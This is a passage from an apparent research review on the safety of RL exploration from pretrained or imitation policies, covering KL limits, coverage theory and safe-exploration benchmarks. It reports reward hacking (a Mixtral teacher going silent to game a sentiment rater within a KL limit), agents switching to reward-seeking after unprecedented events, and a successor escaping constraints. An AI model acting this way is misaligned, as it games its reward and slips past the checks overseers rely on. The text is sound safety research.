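A developer might instead set a fixed limit on how far the trained policy may move from the base policy, for example 1 nat per rollout. How often could the trained policy then cause a catastrophe?

Let $p$ be the base policy's catastrophe rate and $q$ the trained policy's. The cheapest way to get from $p$ to $q$ is to make every catastrophic rollout likelier by the same factor, $q/p$, and every other rollout less likely by the same factor, $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Any further reshuffling within either group only adds to the divergence. The minimum cost is therefore

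$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $D = 1$, the numerical solution is $q \approx 0.095$, so an allowance of 1 nat permits a catastrophe rate of about 9.5%. The two terms at this value are $0.095 \times \ln 95{,}000 \approx 1.09$ and $0.905 \times \ln 0.905 \approx -0.09$, which sum to about 1.

The rate can rise this far because KL divergence is an average over all rollouts. Catastrophic rollouts have become 95,000 times more likely, but they make up less than a tenth of all rollouts, and the rest have become only about 10% less likely.

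A stricter rule would say that no single rollout may become more than $e$ (about 2.7) times likelier:

$$\pi(x) \le e\,\pi_0(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Adding this up over all catastrophic rollouts gives $q \le e\,p$, or about 2.7 in a million. A policy that obeys this cap is also within 1 nat of the base policy, because the logarithm in the definition never exceeds 1. The 1-nat limit alone permits a catastrophe rate about 35,000 times higher than the cap does.

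The table gives the highest permitted catastrophe rate for other allowances. In the last column, an allowance of $k$ means that no rollout may become more than $e^k$ times as likely as it was.

| Allowance per rollout | KL limit, base rate 1 in a million | KL limit, base rate 1 in a trillion | Cap on every rollout, base rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.05% | 1.01 in a million |
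| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.47% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 39% | 2.2% |

Making the base policy a million times safer only cuts the catastrophe rate permitted by a 1-nat limit from 9.5% to 4.3%. A per-token limit can also be misleading, because 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token rollout. These figures are upper limits, which training would approach only if the reward favoured catastrophe.

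The 2016 paper expressed the hope that exploration away from a demonstrated policy could be "limited in magnitude". A small move as measured by KL divergence can still be disastrous. Tightly capping how much the probability of any rollout can change does keep exploration safe, provided the base policy was safe, but it limits good behaviour equally. If no rollout can become more than 2.7 times as likely, a skill that the base policy shows in 1 rollout in 1,000 could rise to only 2.7 in 1,000, so a cap this tight could not be used to teach a model to do something new reliably.

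*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose the cap. The user states how much risk is tolerable. The method then uses records of a safe policy's behaviour to estimate how risky the new policy would be under different caps, and picks the loosest cap that stays within the tolerance, with a margin for the limited data. To act, the agent draws actions from the new policy and rejects some of them so that the cap holds. Prinster and colleagues prove that this keeps average harm within the stated tolerance. In their experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes improved results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that nobody could make.

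The method needs a policy that is already safe, an environment that responds as it did before, and enough records. Certifying a rate of one in a million would presumably take roughly a million recorded rollouts, which may be feasible for a chatbot but not for a helicopter.

### Why an imitator leaves room for new behaviour

So far we have taken the base policy's catastrophe rate as given. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a policy learned by imitation will give too much probability to some actions its demonstrators would never take, and that reinforcement learning can find those actions.

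Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator makes the divergence *from the demonstrators to the imitator* small, so the imitator assigns reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrators do. But it may also do things they never would. If a human cleaner never puts a wet mop in an outlet and an imitator does so once in a million rollouts, a trained policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence to the imitator but infinite divergence to the human.

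Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. It halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length, and updates by Bayes' rule on what the demonstrators do. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the reward is imperfect, so that a policy that gets nearly the maximum reward is probably dangerous.

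For any hypothesis about the demonstrators and any event that has never happened, there is a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event and afterwards predicts that the demonstrators will pursue maximum reward. Both fit all past data equally well. The second loses weight only for being longer, since its program must also describe the event, the reward and a search for a high-scoring policy. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator must give reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ once the event occurs.

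An agent under a KL limit can wait for the event and then switch. The switch adds about $\Delta$ bits to the KL divergence only once, however long the agent acts afterwards. If $\Delta$ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the agent could make it with certainty by adding about 14 nats to the divergence.

More demonstrations hardly help. As they accumulate, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. They also point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the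 time.

No real model is an ideal Bayesian, so they also ran an experiment. Mixtral, an open language model from the company Mistral, played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic sentiment rater. The base policy was Mixtral without this training, and the network's design guaranteed that the teacher's total KL divergence from it stayed within a limit of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

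With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rater scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half a point. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. It used much of its allowance at the start, but continuing the silence used very little, because a text predictor assigns high probability to an established pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. A separate language model that compared transcripts preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 89% of pairs, and to the 10-nat one in 85%.

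When conversations were longer but the total KL allowance stayed the same, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence rather than KL per token. They also note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained policy had moved further from human behavior than from the model of human behavior.

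A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say current models and training are too weak to show the full failure. The experiment also didn't test whether near-maximal reward generally comes from simple policies, which the theorem relies on. It does show that a model can adopt a simple, unhumanlike pattern while staying within a limit that sounds strict. That counts against premise 4 as a defence against purposeful overreach. The part of the argument about unprecedented events also applies to unfamiliar hazards, because an imitator has no grounds for confidence about what people would do in a situation they have never faced.

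### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three plausible models of a cleaner facing some stain give probabilities of 70%, 80% and 100% to using a cloth, and 30%, 20% and 0% to using an unknown foam. The pessimistic imitator gives the cloth 70% and the foam 0%. The remaining 30% is the chance that it asks a person what to do.

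If the set includes the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then guaranteed to be within the same limit of the demonstrator. The agent asks for help less often as it learns, but a person has to be available to answer, and nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. Because the guarantee is a KL limit, it excludes actions the demonstrator would never take but permits large increases in actions the demonstrator takes rarely.

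In a reply to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens. A conversation made of silence might look odd in summary even if each token seemed likely. The reader wasn't sure that odd summaries would also be improbable, and thought this would need testing.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement that the agent stay close to imitation but keep the idea of asking for help. Their agent maximizes reward most of the time. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also assigns some probability to a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. If $L$ is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss triggers this handover, even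 if the agent would otherwise receive the maximum reward.

A new event causes such a drop because the agent can't exclude the hypothesis that everything changes once the event occurs. The probability left on such hypotheses undermines the KL limit, but here it makes the agent cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent will never bring about a given simple event before a mentor has done so. The agent also lets a mentor explore at random times, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million, and it eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better.

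Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent is only theoretical, because nobody can compute it exactly. It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may miss useful discoveries that its mentors would never make. And it might build a successor that lacks its constraints.

### What developers do now

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a base policy. Since then, some prominent training recipes have weakened or removed the penalty. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *ARMOR* that DAPO, a well-known 2025 method for training reasoning models, has no KL penalty, and that DeepSeek-R1 used a penalty weight $\beta$ of only 0.001. With that weight, one extra point of reward would in theory justify up to 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

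Huang and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty would help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its accuracy on competition problems peaked, then continued training with penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, accuracy fell even though the training reward kept rising. Values of $\beta$ up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

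They attribute this partly to the direction of the penalty, which is large when a model produces outputs that the reference model rarely would, but small when it stops doing things the reference model often does. This could matter for safety too. If a base policy checks for a backup in half of its rollouts, a trained policy that never checks incurs a penalty of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats. If the base policy checks 90% of the time, the penalty is 2.3 nats.

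The study's own method, ARMOR, also drops the penalty. It adds a correct answer from the reference model to each group of training attempts, so that training keeps including solutions the model could already produce. This kept accuracy rising for longer. The study measured mathematical ability and not harm, so its results don't show whether the penalty prevents accidents, but they suggest why developers might not want a strong one.

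In these experiments, the reference model was the best version so far, not the original base policy. Penalizing distance from the base policy made performance deteriorate quickly. DAPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, but only relative to the policy just before the update. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, shows with a simple example why limiting each update doesn't limit the total change. If a bell-shaped distribution shifts the same small distance in the same direction $K$ times, its KL divergence from the starting point is $K^2$ times that of a single shift. One hundred updates of 0.01 nats each would then put the policy 100 nats from where it began.

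## Proofs about how much exploration is still needed

Several theorems address how much trial and error an agent still needs when it starts from a policy copied from people. The most encouraging one is more than twenty years old.

### Learning from a teacher

In the early 2000s, the learning algorithms with the best guarantees sent the agent into states it knew little about until it had an accurate model of nearly everything it could reach. For a helicopter, those states include many kinds of crash. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent with a teacher doesn't need this kind of exploration. They were working on a self-flying helicopter at the time, and their first crash happened when a human pilot explored by pushing the control sticks to their extremes, which made the rotor head break apart in mid-air.

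Their algorithm has three steps:

1. A teacher performs the task several times, and the agent records every state and action.
2. The agent uses all its data so far to model how the environment responds to actions, and works out the best policy according to that model.
3. It runs this policy on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the agent stops. If not, it adds the new data and goes back to step 2.

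The agent always does what it currently believes is best and never acts in order to learn. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent ends with a policy whose average total reward is at most $\alpha$ below the teacher's. The number of rounds this takes is at most polynomial in $1/\alpha$, $1/\delta$, the length of the task, the largest reward, and the number of states and actions.

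The proof works because every failed attempt is informative. The teacher's recordings make the model accurate about the teacher's own policy. The agent could have chosen that policy, so whatever it chose instead must have looked at least as good in the model. If the chosen policy does much worse than the teacher's in reality, the agent must have visited states where the model was inaccurate. It now has data from those states, and such failures can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate in every state that matters.

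That limit can be enormous. For a robot with 100 possible positions, 4 possible moves and 10 steps per trial, with a reward of up to 1 per step, an allowed shortfall of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof permits about $2\times10^{16}$ rounds. Results in practice have been much better, and Abbeel and Ng report that none of the dozens of policies they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the human pilot had. But that is an observation from experience, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of crashes. It assumes that the agent knows the reward, that the environment has finitely many states or follows fairly simple linear equations, and that every trial starts afresh, so that a crash affects only one trial.

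The result therefore supports the stronger promise of 2016 if exploration means acting in order to learn. If exploration means acting without a good idea of what will happen, every failed round still counts as exploration. The agent makes no random blunders, but it may misread many situations.

The proof assumes only that the initial data makes the model accurate for at least one good policy, and even poor demonstrations can do this if they pass through the right states. This helps premise 1, because not everyone who writes on the web is an expert. However, the data must include what happened after each action, which much human writing leaves out.

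### Coverage

Abbeel and Ng's agent builds a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Language models usually learn from their own successful attempts instead, so they must sometimes succeed by chance. If the base policy succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a base model's coverage as the expected number of attempts it needs to succeed at a task, averaged over tasks, so lower is better. This average depends heavily on the hardest tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on half of its tasks, and once in 10,000 attempts on the rest, has an average success rate of about 25% but needs about 5,000 attempts per task on average.

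Pretraining tends to produce good coverage, according to Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. They measure how often a response drawn from the training data is at least $N$ times rarer in the model's output than in the data:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y)}{\hat\pi(y)} \ge N\right],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the data and $\hat\pi$ is the model. They prove that drawing about $N$ attempts and keeping the best one works well if this number is small for good responses, and fails if it is large. They also prove that next-token prediction makes it small faster than one would expect from the prediction loss, which can stay high for long texts even when coverage is good.

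The theorem strongly supports premise 2, but this support depends on premise 1. Chen and colleagues assume that the data contains good responses to the task reasonably often, and they see little hope for coverage otherwise. The theorem also applies to everything else in the data, including destructive advice.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* shows that coverage is hard to do without. It defines a coverage coefficient

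$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

which is the largest factor by which the best policy $\pi^*$ makes any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ likelier than the base policy $\pi_0$ does. (The best policy here is the best one under a KL penalty.) In the worst case, an algorithm must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C$, up to a ceiling that depends on the penalty and on the size of the problem. The proof hides a single good response among very many. The algorithm can search through possible settings of the model, which takes exponentially long, or keep sampling until the good response turns up.

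But a model can draw a sample without trying it out. The same paper gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that writes many drafts and sends a pair for scoring only if it differs enough from the drafts already scored. The number of drafts still grows with $C$, but the number of scored responses doesn't depend on it. Standard methods score every draft, so both numbers grow. This matters for safety because an agent that wrote 10,000 drafts and ran 50 would have only 50 chances to do harm.

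The saving is harder to get in long tasks. An agent can't draft its twentieth command before seeing the output of the nineteenth, unless it has a good simulator. The proof covers single responses from a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer.

### Counting the harmful attempts

Suppose the base policy completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, and 1 attempt in 1,000 does harm. The first success then takes 10,000 attempts on average, and about 10 of the attempts before it do harm. In general, with a success rate of $p$ and a harm rate of $h$, the expected number of harmful attempts before the first success is

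$$\frac{h}{p} = \frac{0.001}{0.0001} = 10,$$

and the chance of succeeding before doing any harm is $p/(p+h)$, or about 9%. The agent behaves harmlessly 99.9% of the time and will still probably have an accident before it has anything to learn from. If a better prior cut the harm rate to one in a million, the expected number of harmful attempts would fall to 0.01.

So premise 3 isn't enough to make accidents rare for each skill learned. Nearly all of the agent's trials may be sensible, but if successes are much rarer than accidents, accidents will come first. This is most likely in tasks far from human practice. For example, suppose a task includes some steps that people have rarely written about, the base policy gets each one right one time in ten, and the harm rate stays at 1 in 1,000 attempts.

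| Unfamiliar steps | Attempts per success | Harmful attempts before first success | Chance of harm before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 6 | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 100 million | 100,000 | 99.999% |

These figures are for an agent that learns nothing from failure. If the reward penalizes harm, the harm rate should fall during training. But unfamiliar steps are probably more dangerous than familiar ones, so assuming a fixed harm rate may underestimate the harm.

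Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that this kind of growth occurs in a simplified language model. When the base model gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of scored attempts needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. When the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Scoring each step separately removes the exponential growth. In the example above, an agent that could check and repeat each step would need about 80 tries to get through eight unfamiliar steps, instead of 100 million. Going back a step is easy when generating text, but it doesn't help an agent whose wrong step has already wiped the disk.

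Coverage can also get worse during training. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least about one time in six, but a basic policy-gradient method makes that response extremely rare before the policy learns to prefer it. The average reward rises the whole time. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve is too weak to protect the best response. They solve this by repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest version of the policy. This makes learning efficient but removes the fixed link to human data that premise 4 depends on.

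If a model almost never succeeds, ordinary methods make little progress because nearly every attempt scores zero. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes giving the model a bonus for responses that differ from its others, as measured by its internal representations. This brings back deliberate exploration in the first sense. The search should be less wild than R-max's because the pretrained model's representations help determine what counts as new, but a new way to break something can earn the bonus just as a new proof can.

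### The price of guaranteed optimality

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied how much an agent would have to explore to become as good as possible in whatever world it was in. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacitated here means that the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself, even if it tries. A real-world agent with so few options could do very little.

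The theorem's only assumption about the true environment is that nothing the agent can do leads to nearly maximum reward forever. If the agent put a wet mop in an outlet five times and then stopped for good, there would be a possible world that matches everything it has seen, but in which the sixth time brings maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell that world from the true one, and it must become optimal in both, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every later try, so the agent tries every behaviour infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If one of those behaviours has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, and this goes to zero as the tries continue.

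Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that one of them wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

The standard that dooms the agent is lenient, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if nothing it does makes any difference.

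Human data doesn't solve the problem for an agent with this aim, because the imaginary world in which the sixth try pays off is consistent with any number of demonstrations, just as it is with the agent's own experience. But developers don't need to guarantee optimality in every conceivable world, and nobody trains a language model to meet that standard. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can promise, but it doesn't predict how current models will behave.

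### Agents with weaker aims

An agent that maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs can decide that an experiment isn't worthwhile. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring permanently.

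A prior can protect an agent here. Someone who has read about electricity gives almost no weight to the idea that putting a wet mop in an outlet leads to paradise, so they never need to try it. This protection depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, which is another reason premise 2 matters.

Another weaker aim is to do at least as well as a mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control goes to zero. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares with hidden traps, with a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor. It also beat three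 asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but Mentee may still get into danger when it acts on its own beliefs and generalizes badly.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe can go to zero while it becomes self-sufficient.

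*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, without resets or prior knowledge. The guarantee takes hold very slowly in complicated environments. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the bound on the agent's average shortfall shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. With $n=10$, cutting the bound to a tenth takes $10^{22}$ times as many steps.

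In some cases, an agent can also surpass its mentor safely. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy shows that an agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. This is the coverage condition again, with a person in place of the base policy. The agent does better than its mentor by consistently choosing the best action, which the mentor takes only some of the time. A cleaning robot could become more reliable than any of its teachers this way, but the result doesn't give it a safe way to try a solvent that none of them has used.

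## Experiments that compare learning with and without demonstrations

Researchers can test how much human data helps by training similar agents with and without it. Most such experiments have measured how quickly the agents earn reward, and only a few have measured how much harm they do while learning.

### How much faster agents learn

A reinforcement learning agent usually performs terribly for its first few million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a data centre or a vehicle. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, tried to remove this early period by training an agent on a small number of recordings before it made any moves. A person recorded between three and twelve plays of each of 42 Atari games. A second agent learned from scratch, using a strong method of the time. The agent trained on recordings scored higher over the first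 million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the second agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. A third agent, which only imitated the recordings, did worse than the human player in every game.

Recordings of good play say nothing about the moves the player avoided, so an agent may rate those moves far too highly. Hester and colleagues dealt with this by adding a loss

$$J_E = \max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,] - Q(s,a_E),$$

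where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_E$ is what the player did. The margin $l$ is 0 for the player's own move and 0.8 for any other. If the agent values the player's move at 2 and some untried move at 5, the loss is 3.8, and it only reaches zero once the untried move's value is at least 0.8 below the player's. A cleaning robot trained like this would avoid the electrical outlet without any idea of what happens there. The protection is limited to situations in the recordings, because the agent's own later experience doesn't include this loss.

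Demonstrations made an even bigger difference for a simulated robot arm. For *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) recorded 100 demonstrations of block stacking in virtual reality. In one task, the arm earned a reward only when it had stacked all three blocks. Reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, because random movements almost never grasp a block. Copying the demonstrations without reinforcement learning succeeded 1% of the time, while a method that used them throughout reinforcement learning succeeded 99% of the time.

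Nair and colleagues also tried copying the demonstrations first and then switching to ordinary reinforcement learning, which is closest to what the argument from pretraining describes. This did no better than copying alone. Only the network that chose actions had learned from the demonstrations. A second network estimated the value of those actions, and its poor estimates caused training to destroy the copied policy almost immediately. This defect is specific to one algorithm, but it illustrates that a sensible starting policy can't prevent accidents after training has overwritten it.

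The demonstrations also made the arm take more risks. When Nair and colleagues removed the term that rewarded copying, the arm learned to add one block and then stop, since another attempt might knock the tower over. With the term, it kept building. That was right for this task, but it means an agent can learn its teachers' willingness to take risks along with their skill. Nair and colleagues had also discarded more than half of the recordings because the person knocked the tower down, so the arm saw few of its teachers' accidents.

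The strategy game StarCraft II gives a clearer picture of which use of human data matters. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, and random exploration will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps it takes to use them well. DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore started by imitating recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also ran smaller experiments in which they added the uses of human data one at a time:

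| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, also guided by strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

On this rating scale, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each one lost. A program that does nothing is rated 0, and the game's own "very easy" opponent is rated 418. Reinforcement learning that started from an agent trained to imitate humans reached a rating only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Keeping the agent close to that starting point added another 380 points.

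OpenAI's experiment in Minecraft is the closest of these to modern pretraining. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, collected about 70,000 hours of usable online video of people playing. The videos didn't show which keys the players pressed, so the team paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network that predicts actions from video, used the network to label all the online videos, and trained a policy on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning.

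They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than twenty. The agent controlled the game with a mouse and keyboard. Collecting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacks half the time at random succeeds with probability $2^{-60}$, or about one in a billion billion. An agent trained from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the cloned policy got as far as building furnaces but never smelted iron, probably because the cloned policy did so too rarely for training to reinforce it. Baker and colleagues solved this coverage problem with a second round of cloning, on videos of the first few minutes of play. After reinforcement learning, the resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts and a diamond one in 2.5%,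 compared with 57% and 12% for human players.

The final agent also needed a KL penalty towards the cloned policy, because without one it forgot skills before it could use them. In all three studies, a good initial policy helped much less if later training could overwrite it.

### Why faster learning may not mean fewer accidents

These experiments strongly support the claim that human data reduces the need for exploration. Their implications for accidents are less clear, because they measured scores, success rates, ratings and items, not harm. Total harm during training is the number of steps multiplied by the average harm per step. Demonstrations cut the number of steps needed to reach a given level of skill, so they also cut total harm unless the average harm per step rises enough to offset the reduction in steps.

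Even so, learning can still take many steps. Nair and colleagues estimated that learning to pick up and place a single block would take about a million steps, or six hours on a real robot. Their arm still made a completely random movement with probability 0.1 at every step, which comes to about 100,000 random movements, or roughly five every second. The Minecraft agent trained for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or about 25 years of continuous play.

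Each step can also become more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable. Diamonds in Minecraft are found at the lowest depths, near lava and enemies. An agent that can't cut down a tree will never dig that deep, so the pretrained agent may have died in ways that the untrained one couldn't. Similarly, a software agent that has learned enough to find the administrator's settings could cause accidents that a less capable one couldn't.

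### Counting harm during training

OpenAI built *Safety Gym* (2019) to measure this kind of harm. Simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases. The environment records harm separately from reward. Agents trained from scratch on reward alone took no care to avoid the hazards, because the reward did not penalize harm.

Algorithms designed to limit harm also had trouble. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes how the benchmark exposed weaknesses in constrained policy optimization, a method Achiam helped invent, which tries to keep every policy update within a set limit on harm. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings has to learn what is harmful as well as how to avoid it, and an algorithm can't enforce a limit on harm that it can't yet predict.

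Results also depend on how researchers measure harm. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), most comparisons evaluate the finished policy, whereas Safety Gym's creators proposed averaging harm over the whole of training. Suppose a robot breaks 1,000 vases in its first 100,000 steps and none in the next 900,000. An evaluation of the finished policy would find no harm, while the average over training would be one broken vase per 1,000 steps. But that average would be the same if the robot had instead caused a single accident as harmful as breaking 1,000 vases.

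Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, expected the problem to become more pressing. They noted that most training took place in simulators, where accidents do little harm, but predicted that developers would move towards training in the real world because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate. This has mostly not happened yet for language models, because developers have built sandboxes and simulated users. If it does happen, harm during training will matter much more than it does now.

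### A conservative policy with a fallback rule

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm for exploring with a conservative policy, called SOOPER, shows what it takes to keep harm low throughout training. The rule for when the conservative policy takes over is only one part of it. The whole procedure works like this:

1. The developers train a conservative policy, using recorded data or an imperfect simulator. They make it cautious enough to stay within the harm limit even if the real world differs from what they expect.
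2. The agent trains several neural networks to predict what its actions will do. Where their predictions disagree, the agent treats its knowledge as uncertain.
3. The agent practises a bolder policy inside this learned model. It earns a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain, so it tries to find out about them. A simulated attempt ends at the point where the conservative policy would take over in reality, and the agent is credited with a low estimate of what that policy would go on to earn.
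4. The agent tries the bolder policy in the real world. The conservative policy takes over whenever past harm plus the pessimistic forecast reaches the limit.
5. The agent adds what happened to its data, improves its model, and repeats the process from step 3.

Suppose a small race car is allowed up to 5 units of harm per run and has already done 2. Before it cuts a corner, its model predicts that following the conservative policy afterward would add 1 more unit. On familiar ground, uncertainty might add 1 unit to the estimate, for a total of 4 (ignoring the discount on later harm), so the car cuts the corner. On ground it has never driven, uncertainty might add 3 units, for a total of 6, so the conservative policy takes over. As the car learns more about the track, the uncertainty shrinks and it can cut more corners.

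The optimism in step 3 resembles that of R-max, which explores whatever it has the least data on. But SOOPER takes its biggest risks in simulation, and in the real world it acts more cautiously when it is uncertain.

Wendl and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as the best policy that respects the limit. Its total shortfall over $N$ episodes grows no faster than

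$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

apart from a constant, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If $\Gamma$ stayed the same, running 100 times as many episodes would cut the average shortfall to a tenth. In fact $\Gamma$ grows with the number of episodes, so progress is slower than this. The safety guarantee covers the expected harm per episode, so it doesn't rule out an unlucky run that goes over the limit. It also relies on resetting the system between episodes, which isn't possible after every accident.

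Their experiments are informative mainly because the competing methods started from the same conservative policies. They tested five simulated tasks in which the real environment behaved differently from the one used to train the conservative policy. Two of the competitors were standard methods for learning under a harm limit, which don't guarantee staying within it during training. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, while the others did so only on some. Where another method did stay within the limit, SOOPER performed as well or better. On a further task, from Safety Gym, SOOPER started with a policy trained only on two million recorded steps and again improved without exceeding the limit.

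SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions per second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. The conservative policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while average harm stayed within the limit throughout training.

This makes it hard to credit the starting policy alone for the safety. The conservative start gave the agent a safe policy to return to, but the rule for returning kept its later experiments within bounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning on language models has no rule for returning to a safe policy.

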